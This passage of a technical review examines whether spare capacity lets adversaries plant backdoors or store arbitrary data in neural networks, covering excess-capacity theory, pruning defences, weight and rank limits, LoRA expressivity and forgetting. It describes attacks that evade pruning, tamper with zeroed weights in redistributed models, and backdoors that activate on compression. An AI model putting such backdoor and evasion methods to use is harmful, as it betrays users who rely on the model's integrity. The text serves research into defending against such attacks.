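The classifier has the same three weights and the same VC dimension as before. Only the data have changed, but now the classifier can match the target more closely only by doing worse on the original task.

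Manoj and Blum's example covers any convex body, meaning a solid shape without holes or dents. If the clean data fill the body and the classifier is linear with its boundary through the origin, the excess capacity is zero in any number of dimensions. Such a classifier with a million inputs would have a VC dimension of a million but no room for an exact backdoor. It also follows from the definition that even an enormous network has zero excess capacity if there are finitely many possible inputs and each appears in the clean data with nonzero probability, because no set of inputs is then irrelevant to the task.

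Data that fill the whole space can still leave room to memorise extra points. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule switches label $s$ times, and the learner's classifiers may switch up to $d$ times. To memorise one extra point, the classifier has to switch just before it and back just after it, so the excess capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. A classifier that may switch seven times can memorise three extra points this way if the task needs one switch, but none if the task needs six.

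An image classifier is probably closer to the case of the plane, because nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static and only a minute fraction are photographs. The clean data may never contain a photograph with a white square in the corner. But this is an argument from plausibility, and nobody can compute a real network's excess capacity by listing every photograph it will ever see.

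### What carries over to a large network

Widening a network while keeping the task the same cannot reduce its excess capacity, because the wider network can set the weights of its extra units to zero and compute any classifier the narrower one could. Excess capacity may not grow, though. On data that fill a convex body, a linear classifier's excess capacity stays at zero however many inputs it has. If the larger network has also learned a harder task, its excess capacity can even be smaller. Premise 3 is therefore true of many tasks and false of some, and an adversary cannot tell from parameter count alone which kind a given network has learned.

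The theorems concern data poisoning of a network trained from scratch. The impossibility result applies almost unchanged to an adversary who holds the weights, because fine-tuning cannot find a setting of the weights that keeps the clean answers and changes the triggered ones if none exists. The positive result applies only in part. It guarantees that such a setting exists, and a learner that truly minimises training error would find it, but fine-tuning may not.

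The positive result also relies on the VC dimension to predict how the trained classifier treats new triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum note that a related result on detecting backdoors does not automatically cover deep networks, because arguments of this kind do not explain how such networks generalise.

Another limit is that the definition allows no loss of accuracy. In the cube example, an adversary could use a much larger trigger that adds 200 to $x_3$. A weight of only 0.01 on $x_3$ would then label every triggered point positive and get just 0.25% of the clean points wrong. The excess capacity is still zero, but few users would notice the errors. Manoj and Blum's convex-body example rules out such a large trigger because it has no inputs outside the body, and pixel values likewise have a maximum. Still, an adversary who can tolerate a small loss of accuracy may have more room than the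 measure indicates.

### Removing idle units

If backdoors need spare capacity, removing that capacity should remove them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. A speech recogniser mistook one spoken digit for the next when the audio contained a noise pattern. A traffic-sign recogniser reported the wrong type of sign when the sign had a sticky note on it.

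Their defence was *pruning*, the removal of units from a trained network. They ran clean inputs through each network, measured how active each unit of the last convolutional layer was, and removed the least active units first. Removing the first units had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated them. The next units responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the backdoor failed as they were removed. Further pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs. When Liu and colleagues stopped at a 4% loss of accuracy, the backdoor's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

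The backdoors collapsed only after 68 to 82% of the layer's units had been removed, when accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least for one layer in each of these three networks, because most of that layer's units contributed little to the original task.

It is much weaker evidence that pruning prevents manipulation, because Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that concentrates the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same units, leaving no idle units to remove. They next combined pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. On traffic signs, this reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 99% to 29%, and of the pruning-aware backdoor from 90% to 37%.

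The three-input classifier helps explain why a network can have spare capacity without having spare units. If we replace $x_2$ and $x_3$ with their sum $u=x_2+x_3$ and their difference $v=x_2-x_3$, both new inputs equal $x_2$ on clean data, where $x_3$ is zero, so neither is idle. But the weights $(1,1,-1)$ on $x_1$, $u$ and $v$ compute $x_1+2x_3$, the same backdoored classifier as before, because $u-v=2x_3$. The free direction still exists, but a defender won't find it by looking for inactive inputs.

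Newer experiments fit this picture. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in spiking networks, whose units communicate through discrete pulses. The adversary alters the timing of training inputs without mislabelling any of them. Pruning the least active units, up to a loss of four percentage points of clean accuracy, left attack success unchanged in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network. In the others, success fell by at most 28 points, and the two largest falls had standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so they may be due to chance. The paper's explanation for the backdoor's persistence is that the network learns the trigger with units that also process normal inputs. The experiment left out the step of fine-tuning after pruning.

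In object detection, where a network both locates and names the things in a picture, pruning seems to do more harm than good. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried thresholds from 10 to 90% and found no workable balance between weakening the attack and preserving the detector. The attack's success rate fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50, 60 or 70%, depending on the detector, and by then the detector was breaking down. Against backdoors that make a detector overlook an object, more pruning raised the success rate, presumably because a damaged detector overlooks objects anyway. For the other backdoors, measuring only the success rate would have made the breakdown look like a successful defence.

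The results for language classifiers are milder. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested several pruning methods on a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, 41.73% of triggered sentences still got the wrong label after fine-tuning alone, compared with 31.71% after the best pruning method. When the trigger was a writing style, 28.11% still did after the best method. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 92%. Pruning usefully reduced both backdoors, but they still worked on more than a quarter of triggered sentences.

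All these experiments prune a network after someone has planted the backdoor. Testing premise 3 as a defence would require shrinking the network first and then checking whether an adversary could still fine-tune it. The theory suggests that halving the spare room might stop an adversary from storing a large set of photographs. A backdoor needs only one memorisable set, so a defender would have to remove almost all the spare room to prevent it.

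### Limits on the weights

A defender can also restrict the weights without removing any. Manoj and Blum show how this could work for a linear classifier. Suppose the learner requires every training example to score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. A clean negative example $x$ then has $\langle w,x\rangle\le-1$. If the same example with a trigger $\eta$ carries the label "positive", the learner also needs $\langle w,x+\eta\rangle\ge 1$. Subtracting one from the other gives

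$$\langle w,\eta\rangle\ge 2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w\rVert\ge\frac{2}{\lVert\eta\rVert}$$

A faint trigger therefore needs large weights. If the trigger's length is at most the margin $\gamma$, the weights must have a length of at least $2/\gamma$, although the clean task needs only $1/\gamma$. A learner who caps the length at $1/\gamma$ cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and that failure is a warning of poisoning. The cap does not change the parameter count. But an adversary who has the weights can ignore the cap, and it then helps only if somebody measures the weights afterwards.

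Another restriction limits the *rank* of a change, which is the number of independent directions in which it alters a layer. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one layer that produces chosen changes in a network's outputs. In simplified notation it is

$$\Delta W=\Delta\,Z^{\dagger}$$

Each column of $Z$ holds the signals the layer receives for one input, and $Z^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $Z$ (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none). Each column of $\Delta$ is the required change in what the layer computes for the corresponding input. The columns of $\Delta$ for clean inputs are zero because those answers must stay the same. The formula assumes that the later layers are invertible near the current signals, so that the desired outputs can be traced back to this layer.

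If a layer receives signals of width $n$ and the clean signals span only $r$ directions, the other $n-r$ directions are free, just as $d-s$ were for the linear classifier. If the clean signals span all $n$ directions, any change to the layer alters its output on at least one of them, so the formula gives a compromise instead of an exact solution. Widening a layer therefore adds free directions only if the clean signals do not fill the added width.

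The rank of the change can't exceed the number of inputs whose answers change. The step from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,2)$ has rank one. Limiting an adversary to low-rank changes would therefore do little against a simple backdoor, though it might stop the adversary from storing a large set of images.

Users also compress networks to save memory, by rounding the weights or by replacing a layer with a low-rank approximation. It would be convenient if this destroyed backdoors as a side effect. Evans and Tanner study the opposite possibility, a backdoor that stays dormant until the user compresses the network. They prove that a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights can alter the answer to a given input only if

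$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which the correct category's score exceeds the next-highest score, and $L$ bounds how fast the network's scores change as the weights change. Compression that stays below this threshold cannot activate such a backdoor. Above it, there is no guarantee, and in the paper's experiments low-rank compression reliably activated hidden backdoors in networks whose accuracy had been normal before compression.

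### Putting the capacity back

An adversary who has the weights of a pruned network can undo the defence by adding units or layers before fine-tuning.

Whether anyone would notice depends on how the owner pruned the network and on who uses it. Liu and colleagues remove whole channels, which makes the layer's weight array smaller. An adversary who restores the channels changes the architecture. In their setting, the user specifies the architecture and receives only weights, so a file with extra channels would not fit. A device with little memory may also be unable to run the enlarged network. But many pruning methods set individual weights to zero and leave the arrays the same size. The adversary can then replace the zeros with other values without changing the architecture, and the altered file loads normally. To detect this, the user would have to know which weights should be zero and check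 them.

Someone who downloads a redistributed model has the least protection, because the adversary may have supplied both the weights and the description of the architecture. Only a comparison with the original would reveal the added parts. A user with a trusted checksum of the original file can make that comparison, but the checksum reveals any change to the file, so pruning adds no protection. Reducing capacity is therefore most useful where someone other than the adversary fixes and verifies the architecture.

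### What else a smaller network changes

If an owner chooses a smaller network, the reduced capacity affects other risks too. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, collects findings on capacity, measured by parameter count.

| Risk or defence | Effect of a higher parameter count |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | More effective |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Easier |
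| Distribution inference (finding out general properties of the training data) | Easier, if the network does not overfit |
| Model extraction (copying a network by querying it) | Harder |
| Adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the network) | More effective |
| Watermarking (planting responses that prove ownership) | More effective |
| Differential privacy (adding noise in training to hide individual records) | Less effective |

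A smaller network would therefore be harder to poison and would reveal less about its training data, but it would be easier to copy and harder to defend against inputs designed to fool it. Some of these effects reverse when defences are combined. For example, lower capacity makes it easier to reconstruct training data from adversarially trained networks.

The entry on poisoning matters most for premise 3, but little evidence supports it. Duddu and colleagues infer it from work on watermarking, in which a network with more capacity memorises the owner's planted examples better. The inference is reasonable because such a watermark is itself a backdoor, planted by the owner for a legitimate purpose. For the same reason, an owner who shrinks a network until no adversary can plant anything in it has probably lost the ability to watermark it.

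## What fine-tuning can reach, and what it destroys

Premise 4 is that fine-tuning can reach the spare capacity from the weights the network already has. This may be false because of how training chooses its steps. Each step of *gradient descent* computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A step uses only the gradient at the current weights, so training may never reach a good setting of the weights elsewhere. Most theorems about fine-tuning prove only that a good setting exists, not that training will find it.

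### Changing some answers and keeping the rest

Sohn's group gives fine-tuning capacity an exact definition for the simplest case. Sohn, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization Capacity for Additive Fine-Tuning with Small ReLU Networks*, freeze a trained network $f$ and train a second network $g$, whose output they add to that of $f$. Out of $K$ distinct inputs, $N$ must get new answers and the other $K-N$ must keep their old ones. The added network therefore has to satisfy

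$$g(x_i)=z_i\ \text{ for the } N \text{ changed inputs},\qquad g(x_i)=0\ \text{ for the rest}$$

where $z_i$ is the difference between the new answer and the old one. The fine-tuning capacity of $g$ is the largest $N$ for which some weights achieve this, whatever the inputs, whichever $N$ of them change, and whatever the $z_i$.

If $g$ has one hidden layer (a two-layer network in their count), the number of hidden units $m$ that it needs in the worst case satisfies

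$$\min\{3N,\,K-2\}\;\le\; m\;\le\;\min\{3N+1,\,K-1\}$$

The 3 comes from the shape of the function. Projecting the inputs onto a line, as in the construction by Zhang and colleagues, turns $g$ into a zigzag with one bend per hidden unit. To change one answer among many that must stay the same, the zigzag has to leave zero at the left-hand neighbour, turn at the changed point and flatten out again at the right-hand neighbour, which takes three bends. A long run of unchanged inputs needs no extra units because $g$ stays at zero along it, which is why $K$ drops out of the formula once it is large. If the unchanged inputs all lie next to one another on the line, $N+1$ units are enough. Memorising $N$ answers with nothing to preserve takes at most $N-1$ units, so preserving old answers, however many there are, roughly triples the number of units at worst.

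With two hidden layers, the number of units grows only with the square root of $N$. For large $K$, and changes between −1 and 1, it lies between

$$\sqrt{6N+\tfrac14}-\tfrac12\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6\sqrt{3N+2}$$

To change 100 answers out of a great many, a network with one hidden layer needs 300 or 301 hidden units, and a network with two needs between 24 and 104. The saving in weights is smaller. Splitting $m$ units evenly between two layers gives $m^2/4$ connections between them, so the number of weights still grows in proportion to $N$.

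Sohn and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They fitted a network to 1,000 random inputs with random labels, relabelled some of the inputs, and trained a $g$ with two hidden layers to supply the differences. The number of units $g$ needed to reach a small loss grew roughly as $\sqrt N$, as the theorem predicts. Training was therefore able to find the kind of solution that the theorem says exists, although the problem was small and artificial.

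The size of the original network does not appear in these results. Since $f$ already gives the answers that must stay the same, $g$ must meet the same requirements whether $f$ has a thousand weights or a billion. On this account, a larger original network is easier to alter only if the part the adversary can change is also larger.

Two of the assumptions favour the adversary. The first is that the adversary can add a network. This changes the architecture, which would normally expose the attack, though a wide layer with idle units might already contain something that could serve as $g$. The second is that preservation covers only the $K$ listed inputs. The output also changes for an ordinary input that falls between a changed point and its neighbour, so the guarantee is much weaker than the one in Manoj and Blum's definition of excess capacity, which covers practically all clean data.

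### Changes of low rank

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models with less memory and compute. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. For a layer of width $D$ and a change of rank $R$, LoRA trains $2RD$ numbers instead of $D^2$. After training, the adversary can add $BA$ to $W$ and discard $B$ and $A$, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

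Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask what rank it takes to turn one network exactly into another. Let the frozen network be fully connected, with $L$ layers of width $D$, and let the other network have the same width and $\bar L$ layers, where $\bar L\le L$. Under a mild condition that even random weights satisfy, it is enough that

$$R\;\ge\;\frac{D}{\lfloor L/\bar L\rfloor}$$

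The proof starts with networks that have no ReLUs, which multiply their input by the product of their weight matrices. If each of $L$ matrices changes by rank $R$, the product can change by rank $RL$. Any two products differ by rank at most $D$, so $R=D/L$ is enough. For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee assign a group of frozen layers to each layer of the network they want to match. In all but the last layer of each group, they make the biases so large that the ReLUs pass everything through unchanged, so the group behaves like a single layer. In their experiments with width 16, four frozen layers and two layers to match, the error was close to zero from rank 8 upwards, as the formula predicts.

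A deeper frozen network needs a lower rank in each layer, but about the same total number of trained weights. That total is $2RDL$, or about $2D^2\bar L$, which is twice the size of the network to be matched. Depth therefore helps an adversary with a fixed rank per layer, but not one with a fixed total of trainable weights.

For transformers, weight changes with a rank of half the embedding size are enough to match any other transformer of the same size, although the analysis leaves out the shortcut connections that real transformers have. It also matters which layers change. If a fully connected network has random weights and its first layer stays fixed, changing all the later layers cannot make it match even a one-layer network.

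An adversary wants to match a network that does the original task and also reproduces the target. If a small enough network can do both, a low-rank change to the frozen network is enough to match it. The theorem holds even when the frozen network is random, so we can't use it to predict whether ordinary training on a particular trained network will succeed. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee don't analyse any particular fine-tuning algorithm. It derives the final loss at each rank for gradient training, in a setting not tied to any architecture.

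The rank of a fine-tuning update also limits what it can fit. According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), a rank-$r$ change to a $d\times k$ matrix cannot fit every assignment of labels to $n$ examples once $n$ is far above $r(d+k-r)$. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix and rank 8, $r(d+k-r)$ is 15,936, while the full matrix has a million weights. Doubling the width roughly doubles this value and quadruples the number of weights. A wider layer therefore lets an adversary with a fixed rank fit more, but much less than the parameter count suggests. For classification, the paper advises treating the bound as qualitative.

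Training may miss the best solution by getting stuck in a *spurious local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small step can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. In *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) prove that when training settles, it has reached either a best solution or a spurious one with high rank and large weights. They argue that training usually avoids the spurious ones because it starts with no change to the weights and weight decay keeps the change small.

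The proof assumes that a low-rank best solution exists and that the loss curves suitably around it. In one test, on a sentence-classification dataset, the best solution had rank 749 without weight decay, 107 with a little and 5 with more, so the low rank was partly due to weight decay. The low-rank assumption seems plausible for a backdoor that follows one rule, but doubtful for a large collection of unrelated images.

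*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why low-rank solutions exist. If $H$ holds the signals that reach a layer during fine-tuning, the loss depends on a change $T$ only through the product $TH$. Parts of $T$ that act on directions absent from the signals do not affect the loss, so a penalty on the size of $T$ removes them. Evans and Tanner's free directions exist for the same reason. But Nguyen-Chi and colleagues do not rule out spurious minima.

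A low-rank adapter can fail because it lacks capacity or because it is hard to train. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) tries to separate these causes by bounding the smallest error that any change of a given rank can achieve in one attention head. The bounds can be very loose. With one illustrative choice of constants, the upper bound is about 20,000 times the lower one. The bounds also apply only to where the head directs its attention, and later layers may amplify or cancel the error.

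Measurements are better evidence about premise 4 than these theorems are. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* fine-tuned every weight of a small trained language model on random sequences, and the model stored 3.95 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues got 3.83 when they trained models from scratch at the same precision. Starting from trained weights therefore didn't noticeably reduce how much the model could store. However, the experiment didn't require the model to keep its command of English, so it measures fidelity but not preservation.

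How much an adapter could store depended on which layers it was attached to, not only on its number of trainable weights. With about 37,000 trainable weights, adapters on the model's fully connected layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and adapters on its attention layers stored 2.03. Pretraining the frozen model did not increase the capacity for arbitrary data. A rank-16 adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model, because the random model's output scores were too small. With one extra trainable number to scale the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

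In that experiment, storage per parameter rose with rank, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 bits at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient per parameter for factual material, although total memory still rises with rank. These results may not conflict, because the first experiment measures bits of random data and the second measures successful recall of knowledge. Both find that an adapter of fixed rank eventually fills up.

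### A linear picture

A linear approximation shows how the old answers and the target compete for the same weights. Near the current weights $\theta_0$, a small change $\Delta$ alters the outputs almost in proportion to itself:

$$f(\theta_0+\Delta)\;\approx\; f(\theta_0)+J\Delta$$

The matrix $J$ has one row per output and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. Put the rows for the answers that must stay the same into $J_P$ and the rows for the outputs the adversary wants to change into $J_T$. If $r$ lists the required changes, the adversary needs

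$$J_T\Delta=r\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_P\Delta=0$$

One can solve this in three steps.

1. The second condition confines $\Delta$ to the null space of $J_P$, the set of all changes that leave the old answers alone. Let $P=I-J_P^{\dagger}J_P$ be the matrix that projects onto this space. Then $P\Delta=\Delta$.
2. Substituting $P\Delta$ for $\Delta$ turns the first condition into $J_TP\Delta=r$. It has a solution exactly when $r$ lies in the column space of $J_TP$. A solution exists for every $r$ if the rows of $J_TP$ are linearly independent, which means that no nonzero combination of the rows of $J_T$ equals a combination of the rows of $J_P$.
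3. In that case the shortest solution is

$$\Delta=P J_T^{\top}\big(J_T P J_T^{\top}\big)^{-1} r$$

This is the standard formula for the shortest solution of $J_TP\,\Delta=r$, simplified using $P^\top=P$ and $P^2=P$. Any other solution adds a component perpendicular to this one, so it is longer.

For example, a network with three weights might have $J_P=(1,0,0)$, $J_T=(1,1,0)$ and $r=1$. The first weight affects both the old answer and the target, the second affects only the target, and the third affects neither. The projection sets the first component to zero, so $PJ_T^{\top}=(0,1,0)^{\top}$ and $J_TPJ_T^{\top}=1$. The solution is $\Delta=(0,1,0)$, which has length 1.

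If there are five weights, with $J_P=(1,0,0,0,0)$ and $J_T=(1,1,1,1,1)$, then $J_TPJ_T^{\top}=4$ and the solution is $\Delta=(0,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Its length is $\sqrt{4/16}=0.5$, half the previous length, because the change is spread over four weights instead of one.

The table sets these two cases beside three others with five weights, all with $r=1$.

| $J_P$ | $J_T$ | Shortest change | Length |
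|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, ½, ½, ½) | (0, ½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | none | – |

Extra weights don't help if the target doesn't depend on them, as in the third row. In the fourth row each extra weight has only half the influence, so the total length stays at 1, although no single weight moves by more than a half. The last row has no solution, however many weights of that kind are added, because every weight affects the old answer and the target equally. A larger network is easier to alter only if its extra weights influence the target without affecting the old answers.

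In this linear setting, training finds a suitable weight change if one exists. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the path of gradient descent on a linearised network with squared loss. Applied to both conditions together, the formula gives a path that starts at $\Delta=0$ and ends at exactly the shortest change above. The path doesn't preserve the old answer throughout, though. With three weights, the first step moves along $(1,1,0)$ and changes the old answer, and later steps restore it.

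If the adversary leaves the original task out of training, training ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and the old answer shifts by 0.5. With the five weights of the second row, training changes every weight by 0.2 and the old answer shifts by only 0.2. The larger network in this example therefore forgets less even when the adversary doesn't try to preserve the original task.

### When the linear picture holds

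The approximation ignores curvature. Suppose the old answer also includes the sum of the squared changes to every weight except the first. Then $J_P$ stays the same, since a square has zero slope at zero, but the change of length 1 now shifts the old answer by 1. The change spread over four weights shifts it by only $4\times\tfrac1{16}=0.25$. A shorter change matters mainly because the damage that the linear conditions don't prevent shrinks with the square of the length.

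Lee and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate for very wide networks. If a network of width $n$ starts from random weights and is trained in small enough steps, it stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linearised version. In one experiment, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits. As width increased, the relative change shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the middle layers.

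Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 14 tasks and found that fine-tuning often did behave in this nearly linear way when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) notes that this doesn't always happen, and adds a penalty on the distance from the original weights. With this penalty, the gap between the network and its linearised version can be bounded, but the bound grows with the length of training and with the initial error. The guarantee is therefore weakest when an adversary's target is furthest from what the network currently produces, because the initial error is then largest.

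Output scaling can also cause near-linear behaviour. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. In this *lazy* regime, the weights hardly move and the network learns no new features. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, point out that feature learning is also absent at infinite width, and compute corrections for finite networks. The linear approximation therefore doesn't cover targets that require new features. For the same reason, when there is no linear solution, there may still be a solution further from the starting weights, where curvature separates the target from the old answers.

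### Depth and noisy gradients

Capacity results tend to show that a deeper network can do more with the same number of weights. But depth can also make the gradient a worse guide. The gradient for an early layer is a product of terms from all the later layers, with zeros wherever a ReLU is off. Two similar inputs turn on slightly different sets of ReLUs in each layer. These differences multiply over many layers, until the gradients for the two inputs have little in common.

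*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) finds that gradients in standard feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases. This problem is distinct from vanishing or exploding gradients, because a gradient can have a reasonable size and still be noise. A step that helps with one input may then not help with similar inputs, and the gradient's linear approximation holds only for very small steps.

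The effect of shattered gradients on an adversary probably depends on the target. They could make a backdoor harder to learn, because it needs thousands of triggered inputs to move towards the same answer, and noisy gradients would partly cancel. They could do little harm to storing a few isolated items, because noise-like gradients in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so in the linear formula the target barely interferes with the old answers. These are deductions from the formula, not experimental results.

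*The Shattered Gradients Problem* reports that residual connections greatly reduce shattering. A residual layer outputs $x+F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$, so its derivative is $I+F'(x)$. The identity $I$ passes the gradient back unchanged, so similar inputs share much of their gradients at any depth. An experiment that finds plain networks harder to repurpose as they get deeper may therefore be weak evidence about residual ones. Fine-tuning also starts from a network that has already trained successfully, so the network's gradients must have been usable at least for the original task.

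### Forgetting and size

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new without examples of the original task. Training this way corresponds to leaving out the first term of the adversary's objective, so an adversary who keeps that term should lose less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) finds that networks forget less when just 1% of the fine-tuning data comes from the original training data. Experiments on forgetting therefore show roughly the worst case for how well an adversary can preserve a network's old abilities.

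The main evidence that width reduces forgetting comes from *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021), which found a surprisingly strong effect. The paper considers three explanations: in wide networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, fewer units are active for any one input, and training is lazier, meaning the weights move less from their initial values. The effect doesn't seem to come from parameter count, since *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the result as wide networks forgetting less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters.

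Other papers found little or no such benefit. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one set of CIFAR-10 categories and then on another, with a separate output layer for each set. Wider networks did better on both sets, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first hardly depended on width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) trained networks of increasing width on a sequence of tasks, and the weights moved a good deal even in networks wider than those used in practice. It concludes that real networks are not wide enough for lazy training to protect them.

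Pretraining accounts for part of the disagreement. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less, and *Simple and Scalable Strategies* reports their suggestion that larger models represent different things in more nearly orthogonal directions. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) describes the same reduction in forgetting for large pretrained ResNets and transformers, and adds that it grows with the size of the pretraining dataset. But *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), which reviews this literature, reports that scale helped only pretrained models, and cites a result in which longer training removed the benefit. The classifiers in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* got 30 passes through the data for each task, enough for perfect training accuracy, so the benefit could easily have disappeared there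 too.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* proposes that whether fine-tuning damages what a network has already learned depends on whether the network learns new features. In a lazy network, which keeps its existing features, extra width gives the new task more room without disturbing the old one. A network that learns new features overwrites old ones, and this can happen at any width. This fits the linear picture, where size helps only while the change stays small.

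Studies of language models also disagree about whether larger models forget more. *The impact of model size* cites a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which the larger ones forgot more. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* found the reverse. When trained on scientific papers, its small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while its larger models kept more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), size made no difference to the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. Larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of their old performance when supervised fine-tuning brought them to high accuracy on a set of science questions.

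Some of this may come from how researchers compare models. A larger model starts with more ability, so it loses more in absolute terms when it loses the same share as a smaller one. The comparison also depends on whether both models get the same amount of training or train until they have learned the new task equally well. A large model may retain more of its old ability only because it has learned less of the new task.

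*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on this point. It fine-tuned the Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size, and measured forgetting in nats. Each nat of forgetting divides the typical probability that the model gives the right token by about 2.7. The model with 160 million parameters forgot 3.1 nats, a 22-fold drop in that probability, while the one with 12 billion forgot 0.10 nats, a drop of about a tenth. However, both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one got 75 times fewer tokens per parameter, and these numbers alone don't show that size protects a model. With longer training, forgetting appeared in large models too, and the paper calls it "deferred rather than absent". A model with 410 million parameters lost 1.27 nats after 400 million tokens of code.

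The evidence as of 2026 therefore supports a limited version of the claim. For a given amount of fine-tuning, a larger pretrained model usually loses less of what it could do before. This advantage shrinks as training goes on, and it may vanish between models that have learned the new material equally well. A larger model should help an adversary plant a simple backdoor, which takes little training, but the benefit is less certain for storing a large body of arbitrary data, which takes much more.

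The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. *A Deafening Silence* traces much of the forgetting to the output weights for tokens that never occur in the new data. Changing the training algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models, mostly without impairing learning of the new data. Poor preservation in an experiment may therefore be due more to the training method than to a lack of capacity in the network.

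Forgetting can also work against the adversary, because the network may forget the target if its owner later trains it again. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared how quickly residual networks with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers forget particular examples as training continues. Depth made little difference for examples of medium difficulty, but the 101-layer network seemed to remember hard examples for longer, and these are probably the most similar to an arbitrary target. The paper suggests that even the smallest network may already have far more parameters than it needs, in which case adding more would change little.

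## What experiments show about depth and width

The theory doesn't show how much size matters in an ordinary network, or whether depth or width matters more. A few experiments have varied depth or width while giving a network something like an adversary's target. Most date from 2017 to 2023 and used small image classifiers. Several trained the network on its main task and the target from the start instead of fine-tuning it, so those experiments are better evidence about capacity than about what fine-tuning can achieve.

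### Storing data

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied classifiers trained with an adversary's code. The code adds artificial images to the training set, with labels that encode private training photographs. Nothing in an artificial image predicts its label, so the network has to memorise the label, as in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

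One experiment tested the effect of size on a classifier that judges the gender of a photographed face. The network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output, and only the width of the last convolutional layer varied, from 16 to 112 filters. Each network had to learn the task from about 10,000 photographs and also memorise the labels of 11,000 artificial images. Each label had two possible values and so stored one bit, which made the target 11,000 bits, roughly enough to encode one small greyscale face in 16 shades.

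Accuracy on new faces was similar at every size, but the smaller networks got far more of the labels they were trained to memorise wrong. Song and colleagues conclude that bigger models can memorise more arbitrary data.

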